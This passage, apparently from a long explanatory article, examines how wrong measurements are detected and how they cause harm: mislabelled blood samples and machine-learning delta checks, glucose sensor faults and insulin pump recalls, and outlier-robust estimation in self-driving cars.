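Dunbar, Delaney and colleagues collected 2019 figures from 39 hospital transfusion laboratories in nine countries, which had found 143 errors among 1,394,862 samples, or about 1.03 per 10,000. Nine sites reported none, and the highest rate at any site was 6.5 per 10,000. After adjusting for differences between sites, the researchers estimated 1.23 errors per 10,000 samples in emergency departments, 0.71 on ordinary wards and 0.24 in outpatient clinics.

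These counts include only detected errors, which the laboratories found because a sample's blood group disagreed with the patient's record or with a second sample. This comparison misses the error if the patient named on the label has the same blood group as the patient whose blood was drawn. If 45% of patients have group O, 40% A, 11% B and 4% AB, two patients picked at random would share a group 38% of the time (0.45² + 0.40² + 0.11² + 0.04²). The laboratory also has no earlier result to compare if it has never tested the patient before.

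Estimates of the true rate are therefore higher, but they vary widely. *Identification errors in pathology and laboratory medicine* (2004) puts identification errors at 0.05% of transfusion specimens and around 1% of general laboratory specimens. In *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?*, Raymond, Dell'Osso and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden errors by comparing the blood groups of blood count specimens that carried the same patient's name. They found discrepancies at a rate of 3.17 per 1,000, while their laboratory had noticed only 1.15 mislabelled samples per 1,000 over the same period. This was a pilot study, and other hospitals may do better. But the method misses silent errors, so the laboratory's true rate may be even higher.

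### Comparing a result with the previous one

A blood group is useful for finding labelling errors because illness almost never changes it. Of the 331 errors that Dunbar and Kaufman collected, laboratories caught 152 by comparing the blood group with an earlier one and another 38 by testing a second sample. Most blood tests measure quantities that change, so a difference between two results is much weaker evidence of a labelling error.

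For these tests, laboratories use a delta check, a rule that flags a result if it differs from the patient's previous one by more than a set amount. Some versions divide the change by the time between the two samples. growthcleanr applies a similar idea to children's weights, but it can also use later measurements, which a laboratory doesn't have because it must decide before it reports the result.

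Suppose a woman's blood sample last week showed a haemoglobin of 13.5 grams per decilitre and an average red cell volume of 94 femtolitres. Today's sample shows 9.0 and 93. The one-third fall in haemoglobin would set off most delta checks, but a bleeding ulcer could explain it. A sample showing 13.1 and 82 would be more suspicious, even though both values are normal for a woman and the haemoglobin has hardly changed. Red cells live for about four months, so their average volume rarely changes that much in a week unless the patient has had a transfusion.

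A good delta check therefore uses a quantity that varies little within a person but a lot between people. *Development and characterization of neural network-based multianalyte delta checks* (Jackson and Cervinski, 2020) cites a comparison in which red cell volume did best, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

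Even this check misses many errors, because two patients often have red cells of similar size. In a large German hospital data set, red cell volume had a standard deviation of 7.4 femtolitres. If the values are roughly normally distributed, more than a third of random pairs of patients will differ by less than 5 femtolitres. A delta check with a limit of 5 femtolitres would miss swaps between those patients. A lower limit would catch more swaps but would raise more alarms about patients whose blood had really changed.

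### Detectors that use several measurements

Two strangers may have similar red cell volumes, but they are less likely to match on nine measurements at once. The review *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* reports that Rosenbaum and Baron trained models on patients who had the same 11 tests twice within 36 hours. Another review, *Clinlabomics*, gives their best model's AUC as 0.97.

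A model needs many examples of errors to learn from, and laboratories knowingly see very few. Researchers therefore make their own by swapping results between patients. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, describe the procedure in detail. They began with 799,721 samples from the German hospital mentioned above and kept those with complete blood counts, leaving out samples from the 90 days after a transfusion. They then:

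1. paired each sample with the same patient's previous one, if the two were no more than 30 days apart;
2. grouped the pairs by ward and day, since staff are most likely to confuse patients who are near each other;
3. swapped the newer samples between patients within each group, until about half of the pairs were false;
4. subtracted the older values from the newer ones, which gave nine differences per pair.

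They trained a random forest on these differences. In this model, many decision trees, each fitted to a random portion of the data, vote on whether a pair is false. It found 74.5% of the swaps using red cell volume alone. Adding the variation in red cell size raised this to 85%, and using all nine measurements raised it to 93%. Six measurements worked nearly as well as nine, partly because the analyser calculates three of the nine from the others.

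Farrell, a chemical pathologist in Sydney, compared machine learning models with laboratory staff at identifying mislabelled blood samples. In *Identifying mislabelled samples*, his best model, a neural network, classified 92.1% of the samples correctly, compared with 86.5% for a simple decision tree and 77.8% for the staff. He and Giannoutsos found a similar result for blood counts, where the models had higher sensitivity and specificity than manual review, according to the summary *Machine learning models outperform manual result review*.

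Farrell found in *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021) that a neural network did better alone than when staff saw its predictions and made the final decision. On 510 sets of kidney and electrolyte results, the network alone had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 94.5%. When staff decided, sensitivity fell to 73.7% and specificity to 88.6%, so staff overruled the network more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explaining the predictions may not help. In a later experiment, *Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2022), staff who received explanations trusted the system no more than those who did not.

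However, half of the 510 sets contained an error, while someone working in a laboratory may recognise only a handful of errors in a year. Staff who are used to looking for a medical explanation of a strange result had to judge samples in which the explanation was usually a swap. The experiment shows that the network is better than staff at telling swapped results from real ones, but it doesn't show how staff would respond to its alarms in routine work.

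### Why most alarms are false

Mislabelled samples are rare in routine work, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its sensitivity and specificity are high. If one sample in 2,000 is mislabelled, 100,000 samples include 50 mislabelled ones. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 45 of these but also raises about 4,998 false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real errors, is 45 out of 5,043, or 0.9%. Raising the specificity to 99.5% cuts the false alarms to about 500 and increases the positive predictive value to about 8%.

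The rate of one in 2,000 comes from the 2004 review. Farrell put the real rate at about 0.03% in an interview about his later paper, *A machine learning model for the routine detection* (Clinical Chemistry, 2023). The table repeats the calculation for this and other published rates, with sensitivity fixed at 90%. The last row adds the known and hidden errors that Raymond and colleagues found.

| Source of the rate | Errors per 100,000 samples | Errors found | Correct alarms at 95% specificity | Correct alarms at 99.5% specificity |
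|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, Delaney and colleagues | 10 | 9 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Farrell's interview | 30 | 27 | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| 2004 review | 50 | 45 | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Raymond and colleagues | 432 | 389 | 7.2% | 44% |

The estimated share of alarms that are correct depends as much on the assumed error rate as on the quality of the detector. Sürmeli and colleagues assumed a rate of 0.5%, based on the pilot study. At that rate, with the alarm threshold set to find 80% of the errors, 17% of their nine-measurement model's alarms would be correct. At a rate of 0.03%, about 1.2% would be correct.

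Doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia told a team developing a similar detector that about 20% of its alarms would have to be correct, because too many false alarms might lead them to ignore every alarm (*A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood*, a 2025 Clinical Chemistry interview with two of the developers, Graham and Master). At an error rate of 0.03% and a sensitivity of 90%, reaching 20% requires a specificity of 99.89%.

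Simulated errors are a poor way to measure a specificity that high. The records treated as correct in these data sets include real mislabelled samples that nobody noticed. If three samples per 1,000 are mislabelled, as in the pilot study, a perfect detector will flag them, the researchers will count them as false alarms, and its specificity will appear to be only 99.7%. Sürmeli and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably contain such errors but assumed for the study that there were none.

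### A trial on real samples

Farrell, Makuni and colleagues (2023), in *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection*, tested a detector on real errors in a public hospital laboratory. It also used decision trees, but built them one after another, each correcting the mistakes of the earlier ones. Unlike previous detectors, it could handle missing values. They trained it on 135,128 current and previous blood counts, then ran it for 22 weeks on 38,187 new results that had already passed the laboratory's usual checks.

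The researchers investigated only the five most suspicious samples each week to limit false alarms. They compared the blood group and other inherited markers on the red cells with those of the patient's previous sample. Of the 110 samples investigated, 12 were mislabelled, a positive predictive value of 10.9%. According to Farrell, the model found errors at six times the rate of the standard procedures.

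We cannot calculate the model's sensitivity from the trial, because nobody tested the other 38,077 samples. If the error rate was 0.03%, the whole set contained about 11 errors and the model caught practically all of them. If the rate matched the pilot study's rate for hidden errors, there were about 121 and the model missed nine out of ten.

Doctors had already received the false results by the end of each week, so a detector in daily use needs a fixed threshold that it can apply at once. Farrell's team proposed two. The stricter one would flag four samples in 10,000, and 60% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss a quarter of the errors that the looser one finds. At those rates, it would have raised about 15 alarms in the trial's 38,187 results and caught nine of the 12 known errors. The threshold therefore seems to be based on very few cases, and Farrell asked for more data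 to verify it. His hospital's IT department also told him that connecting the model to its systems would be slow and expensive.

The Philadelphia team checked its model differently, by running it on blood counts from before and after the hospital began requiring staff to scan barcodes on the patient and the tube when they drew blood, a change made several years earlier. The model flagged errors at roughly the published rate before the change and at a much lower rate afterwards. This is good evidence that many of the flagged errors were real, although it does not confirm any particular one. At the time of the interview, the team was still working towards using the model in the clinic.

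Barcode scanning prevents some errors before a detector has to find them. In the study by Dunbar, Delaney and colleagues, emergency departments that used it had 0.66 errors per 10,000 samples, compared with 2.08 in those that did not. Errors still occur when staff skip the scan or do it incorrectly, for example by scanning a wristband that is not on the patient. Dunbar and Kaufman found 43 such errors. As scanning makes errors rarer, a larger share of the detector's alarms are false. If scanning reduced the error rate from 30 to 10 per 100,000, the positive predictive value of a detector with 99.5% specificity would fall from 5.1% to 1.8%, and staff would have almost as many false alarms to investigate as before.

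## Glucose sensors that read falsely low

A continuous glucose monitor measures a diabetic person's glucose level every few minutes. Many wearers use the readings to decide what to eat and how much insulin to take, and some insulin pumps automatically adjust their delivery in response. A false reading can therefore change someone's treatment within minutes, before a laboratory or a doctor could check it.

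The sensor is a thin filament that sits just under the skin, in the fluid between the cells. An enzyme on the filament reacts with glucose and produces a small electric current that increases with the glucose level. Software converts the current into a concentration, usually with a factory-set formula. American devices report glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and doctors generally consider anything below 70 low. People treat low glucose with sugar and high glucose with insulin. Low glucose can quickly make a person unconscious, whereas high glucose usually causes harm more slowly.

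### The FreeStyle Libre 3 correction

On 24 November 2025, the American manufacturer Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low. Abbott (2025) found the fault through internal testing and traced it to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and the company estimated that half of them had already expired or been used. The fault was in the sensor hardware rather than a learned model, and the readers and phone apps that display the results were working properly.

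By then Abbott had received reports from around the world of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths "potentially associated" with the fault. The Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, which reproduces the first official warning, dates these figures to 14 November. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. In February the agency put the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

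These figures count reports, and neither notice explains how anyone linked a particular injury to a sensor. The FDA calls the injuries "associated" with the sensors, while Abbott calls them "potentially associated". People with diabetes can have dangerously high glucose even when their sensors work, so some of the reported injuries may have had other causes. Other injuries probably went unreported. Only 57 of the first 736 events, and none of the deaths, occurred in the United States. Those 57 events amount to about one report for every 26,000 American sensors already used or expired. Abbott does not say how many sensors other countries received, so we cannot tell whether the fault did more harm there or people reported it more often.

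The FDA says a false low can injure wearers by leading them to eat carbohydrates they don't need, or to skip or delay a dose of insulin. Either decision raises glucose that was already normal or high. The agency advises wearers to check with a finger-prick blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms. But a moderate error may cause no symptoms for hours, and the FDA cleared these sensors to replace most finger-prick tests.

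An earlier Libre 3 recall involved the opposite danger. Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* (2024) reported that certain sensors gave inaccurate readings that could lead to severe low blood sugar. A falsely high reading could do this by making someone take too much insulin. The update listed two injuries and no deaths.

### What sensor faults look like in the data

The easiest fault to notice is a dropout, in which the sensor or its radio link stops sending readings, but it can be dangerous if the software fills the gap incorrectly. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes pump software that interpolated the glucose trend incorrectly if the reading at the start or end of a gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The largest number that fits into one byte is 255, so the software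 may have stored larger readings as much smaller numbers, but the record gives the cause only as a software design change. The recall covered 85 pumps. Tandem Diabetes Care, the manufacturer, phoned the customers and told them to turn off automatic adjustment, which left the pump delivering insulin at the rates they had programmed.

Other faults produce false readings instead of missing ones. Electrical interference can cause a spike, a single reading far from its neighbours. Pressure on the sensor, typically from the wearer lying on it while asleep, can reduce the flow of fluid around the filament and cause a false low that ends when the wearer turns over. A sensor can also drift, becoming less accurate over days. A manufacturing fault can give every sensor in a batch the same steady bias.

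The table below compares three of these faults, using invented readings from half an hour of sleep. The last column assumes a constant bias of 50 mg/dL because neither Libre 3 notice gives the size of the real error.

| Time | True glucose (mg/dL) | Spike | Lying on the sensor | Steady bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 110 |
| 02:05 | 161 | 161 | 138 | 111 |
| 02:10 | 162 | 240 | 112 | 112 |
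| 02:15 | 163 | 163 | 90 | 113 |
| 02:20 | 164 | 164 | 88 | 114 |
| 02:25 | 165 | 165 | 125 | 115 |
| 02:30 | 166 | 166 | 165 | 116 |
| Largest change in five minutes | 1 | 79 | 40 | 1 |

A range check flags none of these errors, because every reading in the table is a possible glucose level. A rule that flags changes of more than 20 mg/dL in five minutes catches the spike and the pressure error, since glucose rarely changes that fast. It cannot catch the steady bias, which cancels out when the rule subtracts one reading from the next. The biased readings also look healthier than the true ones.

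The same rule also fails to detect drift, but for a different reason. A sensor whose readings drift down by 3 mg/dL a day will read 45 mg/dL too low after 15 days, but the error grows by only about 0.01 mg/dL between readings five minutes apart.

### Why one trace cannot reveal a steady bias

Comparing a reading with the wearer's own history doesn't help either. Suppose a faulty sensor turns every true level G into a reading aG + b, where a is positive. The median changes in the same way as the readings, and the median absolute deviation is multiplied by a. Both a and b therefore cancel in the modified score from the potassium example, leaving every score unchanged. A robust estimator doesn't protect against this, because all of the readings are wrong. For the same reason, growthcleanr would miss a scale that always reads 5 kg too heavy.

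When a wearer replaces a healthy sensor with one that reads 50 mg/dL too low, the average reading drops suddenly, which can reveal the fault. But a change of diet or medicine could also lower the average, and there would be no drop if the old sensor came from the same faulty batch. A finger-prick test is better evidence because it does not depend on the sensor. A second sensor, the usual remedy in self-driving cars, helps only if it does not share the fault.

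The manufacturer has an advantage because it can compare many wearers. Suppose people's average glucose levels have a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL. One person whose average is 50 mg/dL below the mean is only 1.25 standard deviations away, which is unremarkable. The average of 400 people has a standard error of only 40/√400, or 2 mg/dL, so a bias of 50 mg/dL shared by 400 sensors would be obvious. If only one sensor in 50 had the fault, the batch average would fall by just 1 mg/dL, and the manufacturer would need about 40,000 wearers for that shift to equal five standard errors. This comparison works only if the manufacturer receives the readings with their batch numbers and the different batches go to similar groups of people. Testing sensors against solutions of known glucose concentration before shipping requires neither condition.

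### From a false low to high glucose

According to Tandem Diabetes Care, a Libre 3 Plus sensor sends a reading to the company's t:slim X2 pump every minute, and the pump's software, Control-IQ+, adjusts insulin every five minutes based on the glucose level it predicts. Tandem's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID* states that the same software predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead in the smaller Mobi pump.

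A simplified pump shows how a false low affects such a system. The pump predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead by extending the current trend. It aims for 110 mg/dL, stops insulin if the prediction is below 70, and gives an extra dose if it is above 180. A woman's true glucose is 140 and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, so in half an hour it will reach the target of 110. Her sensor reads 50 too low, so the pump starts from 90, predicts 60 and stops her insulin. If it also sounds a low-glucose alarm and she drinks juice, both the juice and the missing insulin will raise her glucose.

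The pump will not stay off indefinitely, because the false reading rises with her true glucose. Once her level is steady at 120, the sensor shows 70 and delivery resumes. But the bias has moved every threshold by the same amount, so the pump now holds her at 160 instead of its target of 110 and gives no extra dose until she is above 230. With a bias of 120 mg/dL, insulin would stay off until her true level reached 190, and the extra dose would come only above 300.

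A sensor stuck at 60 would be worse, since no rise in true glucose could restart the insulin. A person who produces almost no insulin can then develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal buildup of acids in the blood. Someone who lies on the sensor for half an hour while asleep is usually in much less danger, because the readings recover before the missing insulin has much effect.

The Libre 3 notices do not state how many of the injured people used an automated pump. The mechanism the FDA describes, a wearer making the wrong decision, does not require a pump.

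### In the training data of a glucose predictor

Researchers train glucose predictors on past sensor readings and on records of meals and insulin. The model learns to predict the sensor's next readings, so a faulty sensor provides both the input and the answer the model is trained to match.

For example, suppose a person's true glucose moves a quarter of the way back towards 120 mg/dL every half hour. A level of 80 rises to 90, and a level of 200 falls to 180. A sensor that reads 60 mg/dL too low shows glucose moving back towards 60 instead, and a model trained only on such sensors learns that pattern. Given a correct reading of 80, the model predicts 75 instead of 90. Its predictions from correct readings are 15 mg/dL too low at every level. A pump that used these predictions would deliver too little insulin even with a perfect sensor.

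Testing the model on held-out readings from the same faulty batch would not reveal the problem, because its predictions would match those readings exactly. Only readings from other sensors or laboratory measurements could show the error.

The damage is much smaller if only a few sensors are faulty. If one of twelve people in the training data wore the biased sensor, and everyone's true levels were spread evenly over 80, 120, 160, 200 and 240, a least-squares line would predict about 87 instead of 90 from a correct reading of 80. In this example, a steady bias does little harm to training unless it affects much of the data, but it immediately endangers the person wearing the faulty sensor.

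### Detecting false readings as they arrive

A detector can compare each new reading with a prediction made half an hour earlier and flag large differences. How well this works depends on the predictor's accuracy. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used a published glucose predictor with a root-mean-square error of 18.2 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 31.7 mg/dL at 60. A limit of three times the 30-minute error, or about 55 mg/dL, would catch both the spike in the table above and the false low caused by lying on the sensor. If prediction errors were normally distributed and the sensor took a reading every five minutes, this limit would also flag about 0.8 correct readings a day. Lowering it to twice the error would raise the number of false alarms to about 13 a day. Neither limit can detect a steady bias, because the prediction comes from readings with the same bias.

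*ROAST* itself studies deliberate tampering, in which an attacker intercepts a sensor's readings on their way to a phone app and changes them so that a neural network makes a harmful prediction. For glucose, the attacker raises the readings, which could lead the system to recommend too much insulin. The altered readings stay between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a person who has not eaten, or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal, so they would pass a range check. The experiments used data from 12 people with type 1 diabetes and from two much larger sets of hospital patients.

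Elnawawy and colleagues first applied two simple outlier rules to the unaltered data. The modified score, with its usual cutoff of 3.5, flagged an average of 11.9% of the glucose patients' values, and 19.3% for the patient with the most. These values included entries such as insulin and carbohydrates as well as glucose readings. The second rule flags values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the data, and it flagged 3.2% on average. If these rates applied to the glucose readings alone, a sensor that reports every five minutes would set off about 34 alarms a day with the first rule and nine with the second.

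They then trained a single nearest-neighbour detector on data from all 12 people. It flags a reading that lies far from the most similar readings in its training data. The detector missed more altered readings from patient A_2 than from patient A_5. A_2's real readings were normally higher, above 130 mg/dL, so the altered ones resembled them.

The same difficulty affects false lows. If one person's glucose usually lies between 80 and 120 and another's between 150 and 220, a reading of 100 is ordinary for the first and suspicious for the second. A detector trained on both people's data will accept it from either. The second person's reading is a contextual anomaly, where the context is the individual patient.

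Elnawawy and colleagues' solution was to train the detector on fewer people. The method works as follows:

1. It simulates an attack on every patient and scores how strongly the attack changes the readings that matter to the predictor.
2. It sorts the patients into two groups by how these scores develop over time.
3. It trains the detector only on the group with the lower scores, and adds altered versions of that group's own readings as examples of attacks.

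For glucose, this left three of the 12 people. The nearest-neighbour detector's sensitivity rose by 27.8% relative to training on everyone's unaltered readings, but its positive predictive value fell by 5%. Across all three data sets and three types of detector, sensitivity rose by an average of 16.2% with the main attack and 3.9% with a second one, but with the second attack the nearest-neighbour detector's positive predictive value fell from 60% to 39%. Against a stronger, multi-step attack, the method's average sensitivity was 62%, slightly below the 65% of detectors trained on all patients with altered examples.

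Elnawawy and colleagues tested whether training on the steadier patients made the detector worse for the others, who tend to have more readings outside the normal range. Average sensitivity in the excluded group rose from 65% to 71%. They did not report false alarms separately for the two groups, but they attribute the nearest-neighbour detector's extra false alarms on the glucose data to real readings from the patients left out of its training. The patients with the least stable glucose may therefore get more false alarms.

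The settings also make it hard to estimate how many false alarms a wearer would get. Most of the detectors treat about half of their training readings as abnormal, even when all are genuine. Such a detector, trained only on genuine readings, would flag about 144 of a person's 288 daily readings if they resembled the training data. The experiment can still show which training data help a detector separate altered readings from real ones, but a usable alarm would need a threshold that flags far fewer readings. The attacks only raised glucose readings, so the results do not measure how well any of these detectors would find a sensor that reads too low.

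### When the fault detector causes the injury

Insulin pumps also monitor their own delivery and sound an alarm when they detect an occlusion, a blockage that stops insulin from flowing into the body. In November 2026, Tandem recalled certain Mobi pumps because they detected occlusions that did not exist. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), an automatic copy of FDA records, dates the recall to 11 November.

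According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which reports the agency's notice, the pump stops delivering insulin when it raises one of these alarms and does not restart until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment. Repeated alarms can therefore leave users without enough insulin, especially while they are asleep. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. The FDA gave this recall its most serious classification too. Tandem asked customers to stop using the affected pumps and sent new instructions to users of all other Mobi pumps.

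The count is higher than the 860 injuries linked to the Libre 3 sensors, but the two recalls involve different numbers of devices over different periods, so the figures cannot be used to compare the danger per user. They do show that a fault detector can injure people on a similar scale to a faulty sensor. When a blockage is real, insulin is already not reaching the body, so stopping the pump does little further harm. A false alarm stops insulin that was flowing normally and causes the shortage the detector was meant to prevent. Because real blockages are uncommon, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones, as with mislabelled blood samples.

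An earlier fault in the Mobi shows how the detector's response can make a minor problem serious. The pump has a motor that vibrates to alert the user, and its software monitors the motor's electric current. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* explains that some software versions could wrongly detect a failure in this motor. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports that the resulting malfunction could stop insulin delivery and cut the pump off from its glucose sensor. More than 17,700 pumps had the fault, and the company knew of four serious injuries and no deaths.

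Less sensitive detectors would raise fewer such alarms but miss more real faults. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pump, announced in 2026 that some of its pumps could have a small tear in the tube that carries insulin into the body. Insulin may leak through the tear without the wearer noticing. The correction covered about 7 million pumps, about 60% of which had already been used or had expired. Insulet had received 24 reports of serious adverse events and no reports of deaths. The fault does not affect glucose sensors, so the readings would correctly show the wearer's glucose rising, but a large meal or an illness can cause the same rise.

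A pump could respond to a suspected sensor fault by returning to its programmed insulin rate, as Tandem's customers did when they turned off automatic adjustment, and prompting the user to do a finger-prick test. This would limit the harm from a false low. But if the low were real, continuing the insulin could push the person's glucose down further, and they might already be too confused or deeply asleep to do the test.

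## Wrong measurements in self-driving vehicles

A self-driving car estimates its position and surroundings many times a second. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres, so the car also compares the latest data from its cameras and laser scanner with earlier data or a map. Wrong measurements are far more common here than typing errors are in medical files, and they sometimes outnumber the correct ones.

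A laser scanner sends out pulses of light and calculates distances from the time their reflections take to return. Software picks out distinctive points in each new scan or image, such as the corner of a window, and tries to match them with the same points in the previous one. Three correctly matched points in space, not all on one line, are enough to work out how far the car has moved and turned. The software usually finds many more matches, and a least-squares fit to all of them averages out small measurement errors.

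Many matches are wrong even when every sensor works. *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (Yang, Antonante and colleagues, 2019) names incorrect matching as a more common source of outliers than sensor malfunction. If a building has a row of identical windows, for example, the software may match one window with its neighbour, even though both measurements are accurate.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and compares scans taken a tenth of a second apart, so it moves 1 metre between them. Of 100 matches, 80 are correct and 20 pair a window with the next one, 3 metres further along. Each wrong match implies a movement of 4 metres. The least-squares estimate is the average, 1.6 metres, so the car overestimates its speed by 60%.

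### Drawing small samples at random

Fischler and Bolles published the classic remedy, random sample consensus or RANSAC, in 1981. It works as follows:

1. It picks the smallest number of matches that can determine the answer, such as three, at random.
2. It calculates the car's movement from those matches alone.
3. It counts how many of the other matches agree with this movement to within a set tolerance.
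4. It repeats these steps many times and keeps the movement with the most support.
5. It calculates the movement again from all the matches that agreed.

For the six dosing records in the first section, RANSAC would draw two at a time, since two points determine a line. Ten of the 15 possible pairs contain only correct records, and each gives a line that fits five of the six records. A pair that includes the false 160 kg record gives a line that fits only that pair. The false record's leverage doesn't distort the result here because RANSAC never starts from a line fitted to all six records.

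The number of trials depends on the share of correct matches, w, and the sample size, s. If the draws are independent, a sample contains only correct matches with probability w^s. The chance that N samples all contain at least one wrong match is (1 − w^s)^N. To find a clean sample with probability p, this must equal 1 − p, which gives

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − w^s).

The table gives the number of trials needed for 99% confidence. Some tasks, such as fitting scanned points to the surfaces of a three-dimensional model, require larger samples.

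| Correct matches | Samples of 3 | Samples of 4 | Samples of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 72 | 18,900 |
| 40% | 70 | 178 | 274,000 |
| 30% | 169 | 567 | 8.7 million |
| 20% | 574 | 2,876 | 1.1 billion |
| 10% | 4,603 | 46,050 | 4.6 trillion |

The formula is slightly optimistic because it assumes that any clean sample gives a good answer. Three correct points that lie close together can give a poor one, since small measurement errors then have a large effect. The value of w is also unknown in advance, and the car has only a fraction of a second, so engineers cap the number of trials.

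These limits explain much of RANSAC's results in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. To align two copies of a scanned object, they used samples of three and allowed 1,000 trials, which is enough for up to about 83% wrong matches. RANSAC failed at 90%. To estimate a car's position from an image, they used samples of four and allowed 100 trials, which is enough at 50% wrong matches but too few at 60%, where RANSAC failed. With samples of 12 and a limit of 10,000 trials, it failed at 50%.

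RANSAC can cope with 80% wrong matches when the errors are random, because wrong matches then rarely agree with one another, and even a small group of correct ones can have the most support. This is well above the 50% limit on breakdown points, which applies to the worst possible errors.

### Making the problem harder in stages

Another approach, truncated least squares, keeps all the matches but stops distant ones from influencing the estimate. The penalty for each match is its squared residual up to a limit c, and a constant c² beyond it. With c set at 10 mg, the correct dosing line has a total penalty of 100, all of it from the false record, and the flat least-squares line has about 408. The correct line therefore has the lower penalty, which it did not under Huber's loss.

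The correct line is hard to find. A solver that starts from the flat line and improves it in small steps will never reach the correct one. Only the 14 kg child and the false record lie within 10 mg of the flat line, so the other four children don't influence the solver's steps. It stops at the line through the 14 kg child's record and the false one, where the penalty is 400 and no small change lowers it.

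Graduated non-convexity tries to avoid such traps by starting with an easier penalty. A convex penalty is shaped like a bowl, with no false low points in which a solver can get stuck. The method begins with one of these and gradually changes it into the truncated penalty, using each answer as the start for the next step. Yang and colleagues control the change with a number μ, which starts near zero:

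1. The solver fits all the matches with equal weight.
2. It calculates each match's residual r. The match gets a weight of 1 if r² is below c²μ/(μ + 1), a weight of 0 if r² is above c²(μ + 1)/μ, and something in between otherwise.
3. It fits the matches again with these weights.
4. It multiplies μ by 1.4 and returns to the second step, until the weighted sum of squared residuals stops changing.

At μ = 0.1, every match with a residual between 0.3c and 3.3c gets a partial weight. At μ = 10, this range has narrowed to 0.95c to 1.05c, so the solver has accepted or rejected nearly every match. The solver therefore settles the clear matches early and the doubtful ones later, once the fit has improved.

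In the 2019 experiments, the method tolerated 80% wrong matches when fitting scanned points to a model of a car, and 70% when estimating a car's position from an image. When aligning two scans, both it and RANSAC failed at 90%, but at 80% it took about 22 milliseconds and RANSAC took 218. The experiments also used the recorded routes of two robots. A robot that recognises a place it has visited before can correct its estimated route, but mistaking one corridor for another distorts the whole map. The method gave acceptable routes with 70–80% false recognitions on one data set and 90% on the other.

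The researchers generated all the wrong matches at random, so we can infer little from these figures about errors that agree with one another. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that graduated non-convexity is not guaranteed to find the best answer, and it fails on the six dosing records. Its first fit is the ordinary least-squares line, on which the 160 kg child has a residual of only 3 mg. The method therefore gives the false record a high weight from the start and ends at the line with a penalty of 400.

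### Certificates and contracts

A car would be safer if it could at least detect that its solver had got stuck. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (Carlone, 2022) describes a way to do this. Minimizing the truncated penalty exactly can take impossibly long, so the solver replaces it with a relaxation, a convex problem that allows extra solutions. Because the relaxation includes all the original solutions, its minimum can't be higher than the true minimum. The solver then turns the relaxed solution into a possible answer to the original problem and calculates its penalty. If that penalty equals the relaxation's minimum, no better answer exists, and the solver has a certificate of optimality.

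In the dosing example, the lowest possible penalty is 100, so the relaxation's minimum is at most 100 and the line with a penalty of 400 can never get a certificate. Carlone reports that the relaxation's minimum equals the lowest possible penalty in many practical problems, even with the relaxations that take less computation. A robot could then use certified estimates and discard the others or treat them with caution. Speed was the main obstacle when this work began. In the 2019 comparison, a solver of this kind tolerated more wrong matches than all the other methods but took over five minutes on large problems.

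A certificate proves that an answer fits the measurements best, but the best fit can still be wrong. Carlone therefore looks for conditions that guarantee the best fit is close to the truth, and calls a set of such conditions an estimation contract.

His simplest contract covers a method that looks for the largest group of measurements consistent with a single answer. If there are n measurements and at least d are needed to determine the answer, the contract requires at least (n + d)/2 correct ones. With 100 matches and d = 3, that means 52. The 52 correct matches are all consistent with the true answer, so the largest consistent group has at least 52 members. Two groups of 52 out of 100 must share at least four matches, so the chosen group contains at least four correct ones, which keep the answer near the truth. The contract limits the error to 2c√k/σ, where c is the largest error allowed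 in a correct match and k is a number of shared matches, here three or four. For the worst set of k matches in the chosen group, σ measures how firmly they fix the answer in the direction they constrain least.

The contract also requires every set of d correct measurements to determine the answer. Carlone illustrates this with 15 points, nine of which lie on the plane he wants to find. Nine is exactly the required number, but four of the nine lie on a straight line that also belongs to a second plane, which contains the six false points. The false plane therefore fits ten points, one more than the true plane. A car could have the same problem if too many of its correct matches lay along a straight kerb.

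The contract makes no assumptions about the wrong measurements, so it covers even those an attacker has chosen to do the most harm. Its conditions concern the correct measurements, and the car cannot confirm from the matches alone that most of them are correct. The simple contract also applies only when the solver has found the best fit, which usually requires a certificate. Carlone derives further contracts that need no certificate but place stricter conditions on how the correct measurements are spread. Real data often met these conditions in his experiments. However, the proofs mostly cover relaxations that are too slow for practical use. Faster relaxations work well but have no comparable guarantee.

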